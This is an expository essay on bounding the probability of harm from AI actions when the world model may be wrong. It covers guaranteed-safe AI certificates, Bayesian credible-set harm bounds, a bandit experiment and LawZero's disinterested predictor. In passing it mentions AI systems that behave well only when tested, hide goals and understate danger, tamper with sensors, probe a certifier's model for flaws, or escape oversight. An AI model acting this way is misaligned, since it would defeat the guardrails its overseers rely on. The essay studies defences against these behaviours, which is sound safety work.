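# Bounding the Probability of Catastrophe When the World Model May Be Wrong

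## What a safety certificate asserts and how its world model can be wrong

A quantitative safety certificate is a statement, backed by a calculation or proof, that a proposed action has at most some small probability of causing harm. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices already have to meet exacting standards of evidence about safety. Some AI researchers want the same for AI systems, and they expect AI to produce much of the evidence. The certifier is the system or procedure that issues the certificate. It derives the bound on the probability of harm from a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the world.

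Suppose a certifier reports that an action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If the mathematics is sound, this bound holds in the world model. Applying it to the real world requires a second claim, that the model leaves out nothing that would push the true chance above one in a million. The second claim is usually much harder to support than the first.

### World model, specification and verifier

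*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the general scheme. It argues that testers can find failures but cannot put a limit on the failures they did not find. It therefore proposes that AI systems come with a guarantee, which requires three components. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows, in a form that others can audit, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

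*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a machine that synthesises DNA and similar molecules. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification forbids sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxins, and an AI agent must verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for a human to read. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9, and the paper argues that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

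In the formal definition given by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, π is the policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, and m is the world model. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m). The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Every step refers to the model m rather than to the world itself, so the proof is about how the policy behaves in the model. A participant in the online discussion of the paper gave a toy example in which someone trains a network to predict the rules of chess, then proves that a chess program cannot lose within n moves under the rules the network has learned. Even if the proof is correct, the program could still lose in a position where the network has a rule wrong.

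A separate requirement links the model to the real world. The model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them. No verifier checks this. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and n is a thousand, the real chance of failure may be as high as about one in a thousand, even though the proven chance of failure in the model is zero. Certifying a failure chance of one in a million over a thousand steps would require knowing that the model errs less than about once in a billion steps. The footnote takes ε as given, but finding it is most of the difficulty.

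### Theories, priors and posteriors

Many of the standard terms for describing doubt about a world model come from Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them as data come in. To illustrate these terms, suppose operators at a chemical plant want to open a valve, and the certifier must say how likely the pipe behind it is to burst.

A theory is one complete hypothesis about the world, which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Say the certifier has two. Under one theory the pipe is sound and bursts once in ten million openings; under the other it is corroded and bursts once in a hundred. The prior is the probability that each theory has before the certifier looks at any data, say 90% for "sound" and 10% for "corroded". The plant's records show 1,000 openings and no burst. A sound pipe would almost certainly produce that record. A corroded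 one would produce it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 4 in 100,000. These two figures are the statistical likelihoods of the theories, and Bayes' rule combines them with the priors:

P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the theory after the data. For "corroded" it drops from 10% to about 5 in a million. If the certifier now averages the two burst rates, with the posteriors as weights, it gets about 1.5 in ten million for the next opening, comfortably under a threshold of one in a million. (After only 500 openings the same sum gives about 7 in a million, and the valve would have to stay shut.)

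An upper bound on a quantity is a number that the quantity does not exceed. The average just computed is not an upper bound on the true burst rate, because if the pipe is corroded, the true rate is one in a hundred, nearly 70,000 times the average. One in a hundred is an upper bound whichever of the two theories is true, but it is so high that nobody would open the valve. Proving a bound that is both valid and low enough to use requires another theorem, with its own assumptions.

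The main assumption is that the set of theories is well-specified, or realizable, meaning that it contains the true theory with a prior probability above zero. If the pipe is in fact either sound or corroded, with the burst rates above, the certifier's set is well-specified. A set without the true theory is misspecified. Suppose the pipe has no corrosion, but its steel turns brittle in hard frost, and then opening the valve bursts it half the time. All 1,000 openings on record took place in mild weather, and neither theory accounts for temperature. On a freezing night the certifier does its arithmetic correctly and still reports 1.5 in ten million, when the true probability is one in two.

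### Four sources of error

Someone can get hurt after a favourable certificate for different reasons. The least troubling is chance within a correct model. Even if the pipe is sound and the certifier correctly puts its chance of bursting at one in ten million, it can still burst. The certificate already accounts for this possibility, so a burst does not show that the certifier was wrong.

A world model can also have the wrong parameters. Suppose corrosion raises the burst rate to only one in a thousand openings, not the one in a hundred that the certifier assumed. A corroded pipe then has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 openings, so a clean record is only weak evidence against corrosion. The posterior probability of corrosion is still about 4%, and the probability of a burst at the next opening is 39 in a million, more than 250 times the certified figure. Milder corrosion is more dangerous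 here because the data cannot rule it out. The certifier can guard against this error by using a prior spread over many burst rates, and more openings will gradually narrow the range.

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which processes and equations belong in the model, and the frost is an example. Another thousand openings in mild weather would leave the model's structure wrong while pushing the posterior for "sound" still closer to one, making the certifier surer of a false answer. To find the error, somebody has to think of temperature or test the valve in the cold.

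The specification can also forbid the wrong event. If it defines harm as a burst pipe, and opening the valve sends solvent into a river through an intact pipe, the certificate is true but doesn't protect anyone downstream. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a general definition, on which an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default level and an alternative event would have led to a better one. They concede that supplying the default level and a value for every outcome that matters, as this definition requires, is "to put it mildly, a challenge". Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* goes further and argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour meet fundamental limits, including some from computational complexity and information theory.

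### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty

The guaranteed-safe proposal addresses some of this. In the abstract of the July 2024 version, Dalrymple and colleagues say they want the world model to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty assigns every possibility a probability, as in the valve example, while Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, covers cases where nobody has good grounds for a probability. The researchers call a satisfactory treatment of both a key challenge.

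For the Bayesian kind, they propose inferring a posterior over many theories. Exact inference is infeasible for any rich set of theories, so they look to approximate it with either neural networks that learn to sample theories in proportion to their posterior, or algorithms that maintain a large population of candidate theories and reweight it as data arrive. With more computation, these methods should converge on the true posterior. This is useful for reducing computational error, but it doesn't correct a misspecified set of theories. In the valve example, the true posterior itself missed the frost.

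For Knightian uncertainty, the model may return a set of probability distributions for each state and action, and the verifier must then check the specification against every member of the set. The authors suggest this for human behaviour in particular. A road model can list everything a driver might do, without predicting what the driver will do, and the proof must hold for each item on the list. At the chemical plant, an engineer who suspects that the steel turns brittle in frost, but cannot estimate the probability, could add that possibility to the set. The certifier would then block the valve from opening on cold nights and allow it on mild ones, which seems right. But the set gives no protection against a possibility that everyone has overlooked.

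### Whether any model of the open world is good enough

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks that overlooked and unmodelled factors will dominate in every case that matters. Dickson argues that proofs hold for systems of symbols, and that the physical world is not such a system. When engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory prepared the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, they used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software would not fail through its own bugs, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software made up about 20% of the risk. PropCheck did not model any of the other 80%.

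Biology looks even harder to model. Dickson says that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, over years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. The starting data are also missing, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likened the biology such proofs require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The problem extends to software. A participant in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* pointed out that one can hope to prove a program safe from attack, but proving that it threatens nothing else would require knowing about, for example, every undiscovered flaw in an old database server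 somewhere on the internet.

Some of this criticism goes too far, because Dalrymple and colleagues also describe much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would not require simulating a body. Dickson mainly disputes the hope of proving a failure rate of zero, and grants that using formal models for very rough estimates of failure rates would be far more reasonable. A certificate of one in a million falls between the two, since it allows some chance of failure, but a very rough estimate cannot support a probability that small.

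The proposal includes three replies to this objection. The first is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. This helps only with the doubts that the modellers have managed to express. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible. That may be so, but a plan needs a model that is right along only one course of events, while a certificate needs one that covers every course leading to harm. The third is that any safety method rests on beliefs about the world that could be false. This is true, and a fair answer to someone who prefers testing, but it does not justify a claim of one in a million, which needs assumptions that are themselves very unlikely to fail.

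Steve Omohundro, one of the co-authors, replied to Dickson in the same discussion using the example of bridges. He wrote that the world has some five million of them and that people cross them with more than rough confidence. Engineers have rules for safe designs and know where the rules apply, and an AI could prove that a new design follows them. He concludes that we should design systems so that their safety can be proved, rather than try to prove things about existing systems. The argument is good for bridges, where experience supports the rules, but the proof would show only that a design follows those rules. Engineers learned which rules keep bridges standing partly from bridges that fell, including about a quarter of those from the 1870s, which collapsed within the decade by the figures Dalrymple and colleagues quote. There is no such record for a new kind of action by a powerful AI.

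A better reply is that the model can be very inaccurate as long as all its errors exaggerate the danger. Let p(a) be the true probability that action a causes harm and q(a) the probability in the model. If q(a) is at least as large as p(a) for every action, then any action with a probability of harm below one in a million in the model also has a true probability below one in a million. The proposal to use a model that conservatively over-approximates the effects of the AI system relies on this property. Engineers similarly build in large margins against forces they cannot calculate.

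In the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues, sceptics objected that a model that sets q(a) to 1 for every action is perfectly conservative, but no action ever passes. A useful model must still tell safe actions from dangerous ones. One critic argued that a model used to approve computer code would have to distinguish harmless code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw, which may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI under examination has. A defender answered that the model need only predict the variables in the specification. Cryptographers prove protocols secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use them, and an engineer can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The critic replied that the variables in an interesting specification can depend on almost anything that happens between the action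 and the outcome.

Both seem right about different specifications. "The AI never sends data outside this channel" depends on a few things that engineers control, while "This molecule harms nobody" depends on most of human biology. The exchange also does not address how anyone would know that q(a) is at least p(a). Overestimating every danger in the model does not make up for one the model omits. In the valve example, a cautious certifier might adopt the most pessimistic theory, which gives a burst rate of one in a hundred, but the true rate on the freezing night is still fifty times higher.

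### What became of the programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million towards an attempt to build certificates of this kind. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. A typical limit was a proven upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences. The first demonstrations were planned for fields such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

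In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped the strand meant to develop specialised AI for the job because ordinary frontier models would probably acquire many of the needed skills anyway. Its £18 million went to tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. As of late 2026, Dalrymple is an adviser and Nora Ammann directs the programme, which ends in late 2027. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She still wants a mathematical language that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty and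 express an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. ARIA has brought in specialists in imprecise probability, the field that works with sets of distributions.

The turn to software fits Dickson's criticism rather well. A processor's instructions have exact definitions, so a model of a program is about as good as a world model can be, and proofs about programs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers had the AI model Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification used to take experts years. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models, and so far that looks right. Even a model of software can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified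 systems that attackers broke by exploiting the physics of the hardware. As proofs get easier, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

### Why climate science is a fair comparison

Ammann lists climate modelling among the programme's possible later applications, and suggests that in such fields verifiers may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A stronger reason to look at climate science is that climate scientists have faced the certifier's problem for decades. They have to give probabilities for a planet with, say, twice the carbon dioxide of the preindustrial atmosphere, a state that no instrument has recorded. They can test their models against the past, as the certifier can test its theories against the plant's records, but the state they have to predict lies outside those records, as the cold night does for the certifier.

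Climate scientists have dozens of models and know that every one is wrong, because each has to simplify clouds and other processes too small for its grid. The groups that build the models simplify in different ways. Nobody can assume that the true theory is in the collection, so the field has had to work out how much weight to give agreement among imperfect models, and how to report the answer to governments. The certifier's task is harder in two ways. Climate scientists seldom need a probability as small as one in a million, and an AI agent choosing its own actions might search for flaws in the certifier's model, which the atmosphere does not do. A practice that fails in climate science is therefore unlikely to do better in a certificate.

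## The Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

A certifier that doesn't know whether a pipe is sound or corroded can average the two burst rates, but the average will be far too low if the pipe is corroded. It can instead use the higher rate and keep the valve shut permanently. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule between these two, in which the certifier takes the worst case over only the theories that are still plausible given the data.

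*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, which appeared at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, works out one possible verifier for the scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Yoshua Bengio, its first author, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier would serve as a guardrail, checking each action when an AI system proposes it. The paper gives a further reason not to rely on tests before release, which is that an AI may recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. A bound on each action in its own context would apply to what the AI actually proposes to do rather than to a sample of test cases.

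### The committee and its most worried member

Suppose the members of a committee have different theories that fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of the risk can give the wrong answer when the member with the correct theory is outnumbered. For example, if nine out of ten members see no risk and the tenth, who is right, puts it at one half, the average is 5%.

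The committee could instead use the highest estimate any member gives. Because the committee includes the correct member, that estimate can't be lower than the correct one. But experts are not equally credible, and a large enough committee will include someone who expects every action to end in disaster. The rule needs a way to decide whom to ignore, and Bengio and colleagues use the posterior for this.

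In the formal version, the committee is a countable set of theories (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on). The set must be well-specified, meaning that it contains the true theory. Harm is an event that either happens or doesn't, and each theory assigns it a probability given a proposed action and the data so far. The developers don't have to write a formula for harm, but they do need a process that produces data about it. The paper leaves the design of that process to future work.

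### When the observations are independent

The simpler of the two main results assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like rolls of the same die. Write P(τ | D) for the posterior of theory τ given data D, and h(τ) for the probability of harm under τ if the AI takes the action in question. Proposition 3.3 tells the certifier to find the theory with the largest product

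P(τ | D) × h(τ)

and to use that theory's h as the bound. After some finite number of observations N, the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm, and it stays that way.

A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that, with independent data, the posterior of the true theory tends to one, so from some point on it is higher than any rival's. If the certifier still picks a rival after that point, the rival's product of posterior and h is at least as large as the true theory's. Since the rival's posterior is smaller, its h must be larger.

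Nobody can tell when N has passed. How long it takes depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the truth's posterior to a rival's by the KL divergence between their predictions, which measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. If the pipe is sound, each opening raises this logarithm by about 0.01 nats when the rival theory is that the pipe bursts once in a hundred openings, but by only about 0.001 nats when the rival theory is that it bursts once in a thousand.

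If two theories predict the same observations, the divergence is zero and no amount of data can distinguish them. Proposition 3.3 excludes such pairs by assumption, but they are often the ones that matter for safety. For example, "the pipe is sound" and "the pipe is sound but brittle in frost" predict the same records while the weather stays mild. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an AI agent, because its past observations affect its actions, which affect what it observes next.

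### Keeping the truth in a small set

The second result needs neither assumption and holds from the first observation onwards, but only with probability 1 − δ, where the designers choose δ. They also choose a cut-off α, which sets how implausible a theory must become before the certifier excludes it.

The certifier ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest. A theory belongs to the credible set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory in this set. Proposition 4.5 states that if

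α < δ × P(true theory),

where P(true theory) is the prior of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm, at every time and for every action.

The truth can leave the set only if its posterior becomes very small, and the proof shows that this is unlikely. Let W be one divided by the posterior of the truth, so that W is large when the truth looks implausible. W equals one plus a ratio for each rival, namely the rival's posterior divided by the truth's. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each ratio by P_rival(z) / P_true(z). The expected size of this factor, if the truth generates the data, is

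Σ P_true(z) × P_rival(z) / P_true(z) = Σ P_rival(z) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the observations that are possible under the truth. Say a coin is fair, and a rival theory gives heads a probability of 90%. Heads multiplies the rival's ratio by 1.8 and tails multiplies it by 0.2, and the average of the two is exactly 1. So W does not rise on average, however the observations depend on one another. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale, and this step is Lemma 4.1.

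By Ville's inequality, from 1939, a supermartingale that never goes negative has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a one-in-twenty chance of growing twentyfold, an investor could buy the stock, sell it if that happened, and come out ahead on average. Setting k to 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2: the chance that the posterior of the truth ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

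Because α is smaller than δ times the prior, the posterior of the truth stays above α, except with probability δ. Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the credible set, since the combined posterior in the definition can't exceed one. The set therefore contains the truth, except with probability δ (Proposition 4.4). If the truth is in the set, the highest probability of harm in the set is at least the true probability (Proposition 4.5).

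Proposition 4.3 gives a weaker bound that does not use the set. The bound is the largest value of P(τ | D) × h(τ), divided by δ × P(true theory). The divisor is often so small that the bound exceeds one, which makes it useless for a probability.

In general, Proposition 4.2 cannot be improved. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and only one rival. The true theory gives an event a 5% probability at the first observation, the rival gives it 100%, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If the event happens, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.0055 and stays there whatever the later data are.

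The credible set works well when the data cannot separate some of the theories. If "brittle in frost" has a prior of 1%, taken from the 90% for "sound", its posterior is still about 1% after a thousand mild openings, while the posterior of "corroded" has fallen to about 5 in a million. With α at one in a thousand, "brittle" stays in the set and "corroded" drops out. The certifier then opens the valve in mild weather and keeps it shut in frost. The average leads to the same decisions here, but the plain worst case would keep the valve shut in any weather.

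Bengio and colleagues apply this property to tampering. One theory describes when harm occurs, and another describes when the sensors record harm. The two theories predict the same data as long as the sensors work, so with a small enough α both will very probably stay in the set. If the first theory counts disabling a sensor as harm, the certifier can block even the first attempt to disable one, before any data could distinguish the two theories.

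### Three theories, three answers

Suppose a certifier has three theories left, with the following figures for a proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 0.09 | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| C | 0.01 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Theory C contributes nine-tenths of it, although its posterior is only 1%.

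Suppose α is 0.05. Theory A is in the credible set, as the top-ranked theory always is. B needs a posterior of at least 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0495, and has 0.09, so it is also included. C needs 0.05 and has 0.01, so the certifier ignores it. The resulting bound is 10⁻⁴, slightly below the average. The rule is meant to be cautious, but here it is less cautious than simple averaging because it excludes C, the theory that gives harm the highest probability.

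That value of α was far too high for the theorem to be useful. If the true theory had a prior of 0.1, an α of 0.05 would require a δ above one half, so the guarantee might fail more often than not. To get a δ of 0.05 with the same prior, α must be under 0.005. C is then in the set, and the bound is 10⁻², a hundred times higher than before. Proposition 3.3 also selects C here, and the weaker bound of Proposition 4.3 is 2 × 10⁻². The data and the theories are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from α.

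The right α depends on the prior of the true theory, which is unknown because nobody knows which theory is true. The same difficulty arose in the work on imitation that introduced the credible set. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an AI that copies a demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and otherwise asks for help. They advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true model, and note that the programmers will have to estimate that prior.

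A prior of 0.1 is probably too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), which sets out the research plan that includes the harm bound, favours a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down, about a dozen characters of text, starts at roughly 10⁻³⁰. With a δ of 0.05, α would have to be around 4 × 10⁻³² or lower. Designers could start from a posterior informed by existing science, which should help a great deal, but they would still need a lower limit on the weight it gives to the true theory.

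### From the bound to the total risk

A bound of 10⁻² with a δ of 0.05 does not mean that the chance of harm is at most 10⁻². With a probability of up to 5%, the truth has dropped out of the credible set, and then the bound may be far too low. Counting harm as certain in those cases gives

P(harm) ≤ E[bound] + δ,

where E[bound] is the average of the bound over all the streams of data that the true world might produce. A δ of 0.05 is fifty thousand times larger than one in a million, so on its own it rules out certifying that figure, however low the bound is.

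To certify a total risk of one in a million, δ and the bound together must not exceed one in a million. One could split this equally, setting δ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and accepting only actions with a bound below 5 × 10⁻⁷. With a prior of 0.1 on the truth, α must then be under 5 × 10⁻⁸, so any theory with a posterior above one in twenty million can block the action. If theory A holds 90% of the posterior, the remaining 10% could be divided among about two million other theories in the set, and the probability of harm must be below 5 × 10⁻⁷ under every one of them.

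Keeping the total risk within a fixed limit is harder over longer use. δ counts only once toward that total, however many actions the certifier checks, because Ville's inequality covers all times together. But the limits on the separate actions add up, so keeping the same total risk over a thousand actions would require a bound below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ on each.

The δ is also a probability over the streams of data that the world might produce, before any data is seen, not the probability that the bound is wrong given the data in hand. Someone who fully accepts the prior as a statement of their own beliefs doesn't need the maximum, because for them the probability of harm in the example is the average, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The maximum is for people who don't trust the prior that far but will grant that it gives the truth at least some stated weight. This seems the right attitude for a certifier, and the bound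 shows how much this caution raises the estimated probability of harm.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem small enough to calculate every posterior exactly. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and gets a reward. This one has ten arms, each with some of ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden list specifies which features earn a reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of one. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all have the same prior.

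The agent tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The limit is about equal to the best arm's average reward, so seeking high rewards makes an explosion more likely. Episodes last at most 25 steps.

The researchers compared four guardrails, each of which forbids an arm when its estimated probability of explosion exceeds a threshold. One guardrail estimates this probability with the product rule of Proposition 3.3, even though the data are not independent here. The other three use the maximum over the credible set, the posterior average, and the true list, which a real guardrail would not have. If a guardrail forbids all ten arms, the episode ends.

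In 10,000 episodes per setting, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no deaths when the threshold was low, but many when it was 0.1. This is expected because an agent that accepts a 10% risk of death 25 times in a row has about a 93% chance of dying. The posterior average allowed no deaths at low thresholds. At higher thresholds, it allowed frequent deaths and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

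The results for the credible set depended heavily on α. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α near one, it rejected hardly anything and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The product rule was about as cautious as the credible set with a low α. So the experiment fits the theory, but it gives no clear practical reason to prefer the maximum to the average. It also can't measure very small risks precisely, because 10,000 episodes without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

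The most useful result came from a separate run, in which the agent picked arms at random and neither guardrails nor explosions stopped it. The team counted how often the credible-set bound was higher than the true probability of explosion. The prior of the true list is 1 in 1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above that. In practice the bound was higher than the true probability, and therefore safe, much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true explosion probability of one half, a large α usually gave an estimate below one half. The good overall record came from less dangerous arms, so judging this guardrail by its overall success rate would miss the errors most likely to kill the agent.

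A lower α would fix those errors but add more caution. The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is how much more. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. One possible remedy is a mentor who shows the agent harmless behaviour. The remaining problems mostly concern computation. The credible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. A complete theory of the world would also be too large to handle, so Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds that use partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.

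### LawZero's disinterested predictor

The natural way to approximate the posterior is to train a neural network, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes. The paper describes a "Scientist AI" that proposes theories, weighs them against the data and answers questions about probabilities, but has no goals of its own. Where the network's estimate is uncertain, the guardrail would use a stricter threshold. The paper acknowledges a harder problem, that the network may never find some good theories. It compares the search to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. This is serious for the harm bound because the maximum over the credible set can't include a theory the network never found.

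LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since studied another risk, that the network might develop hidden goals and understate the danger of actions that serve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a suitable training method makes this very unlikely. The predictor learns to match the posterior on a fixed set of data. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor explains what people write instead of imitating it. The paper calls the predictor disinterested because training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world.

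This work builds on the Scientist AI plan more than on the harm bound, which it does not cite. Its guardrail compares the predictor's estimates of the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it, and blocks the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. (Doubling a small probability adds about 0.7 to the log-odds.) The guardrail uses the predictor's average over theories instead of searching for the most pessimistic plausible theory, so in the three-theory example the estimate would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, not 10⁻².

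An average can still support a bound of the older kind. The average is at least as large as any single product in the sum. By Proposition 4.2, the true probability of harm is therefore at most the average divided by δ × P(true theory), except with probability δ. In the three-theory example, with a prior of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the bound is about 0.022. For the one-in-a-million certificate above, the predictor's average would have to be below 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and its error smaller still. It is hard to see how anyone could check a neural network to that precision.

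The central theorem of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues is about training. It sorts all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

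The proof is short because the share of dangerous predictors is at most C × R in every band, and therefore also overall. The strength of the bound depends on how small C and R are. The authors expect C to be small because nothing in the training signal favours dangerous predictors. They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind, such as an escape from human oversight, would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

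According to the paper, this figure is an illustration and the theorem does not assume independence. The figure probably makes R look far too small, because a network that misreads one kind of manipulation is likely to misread it with user after user, so ten thousand errors may be only slightly less likely than one. The paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. A search of a band could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it would not prove the claim even if it found none.

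The argument also does not cover errors caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, agents that others build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

Several of those assumptions are about the posterior. Like the harm bound, the argument requires a well-specified set of theories. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that theories written in ordinary language, mathematics and code can express any known scientific model. They also assume that a guardrail run on the exact posterior would be safe enough over a whole deployment. Safety at each step does not guarantee this, because many small increases in risk can add up.

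Most importantly, the theorem counts a predictor as dangerous only if, according to the posterior, using it would raise the odds of harm too far. In the original valve example, neither theory mentions frost, so a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would still put the chance of a burst on a freezing night at 1.5 in ten million. The theorem would not count this honest and disinterested predictor as dangerous, even though the pipe would burst on half of such nights.

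## What the bound says when no theory is true

The certifier at the chemical plant had no theory about frost, and a certifier for an AI agent in the open world will leave out much more. Its set of theories will almost certainly be misspecified. The posteriors from Bayes' rule still add up to one, so the calculation doesn't reveal the problem. The certifier ends up relying on a false theory, and whether the bound is safe depends on which one.

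### The closest theory, or none at all

Bayes' rule favours theories that give a high probability to the data. The KL divergence of a theory τ from the truth measures how far it falls short:

D(τ) = E[log P_world(z) − log P_τ(z)]

Here z is an observation, and E is the average over the observations the world actually produces. If the observations are independent, each one changes the log posterior odds between two theories by, on average, the difference between their divergences. A theory closer to the truth by 0.01 nats gains 10 nats over 1,000 observations, which multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

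The posterior should therefore move to the closest theory in the set, which statisticians call the KL projection of the truth. Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a limited set of one or more theories. If a single theory is closest, the posterior shrinks to it, as Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) explain in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. They had already proved a similar result for models too flexible to describe with a fixed list of parameters, in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. These theorems need extra conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* where the usual assumption about the prior is not enough.

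If two theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this in an appendix with a fair coin and a certifier that considers only two biased ones. Suppose one theory gives heads a probability of 90%, the other gives it 10%, and each has a prior of one half. Every head multiplies the odds of the first theory by nine, and every tail divides them by nine. The log of the odds is a random walk with no drift, which rises above any level and falls below any level infinitely often. Each theory's posterior therefore keeps returning arbitrarily close to both one and zero.

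For most of this time, the certifier puts almost all its probability on one of the two false theories. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which puts the odds at around 10⁹⁵ to 1 in favour of one of them. If one theory gives some action a 10⁻⁶ probability of harm and the other 10⁻², the certifier will approve the action for long stretches and forbid it for others, even though the coin never changes.

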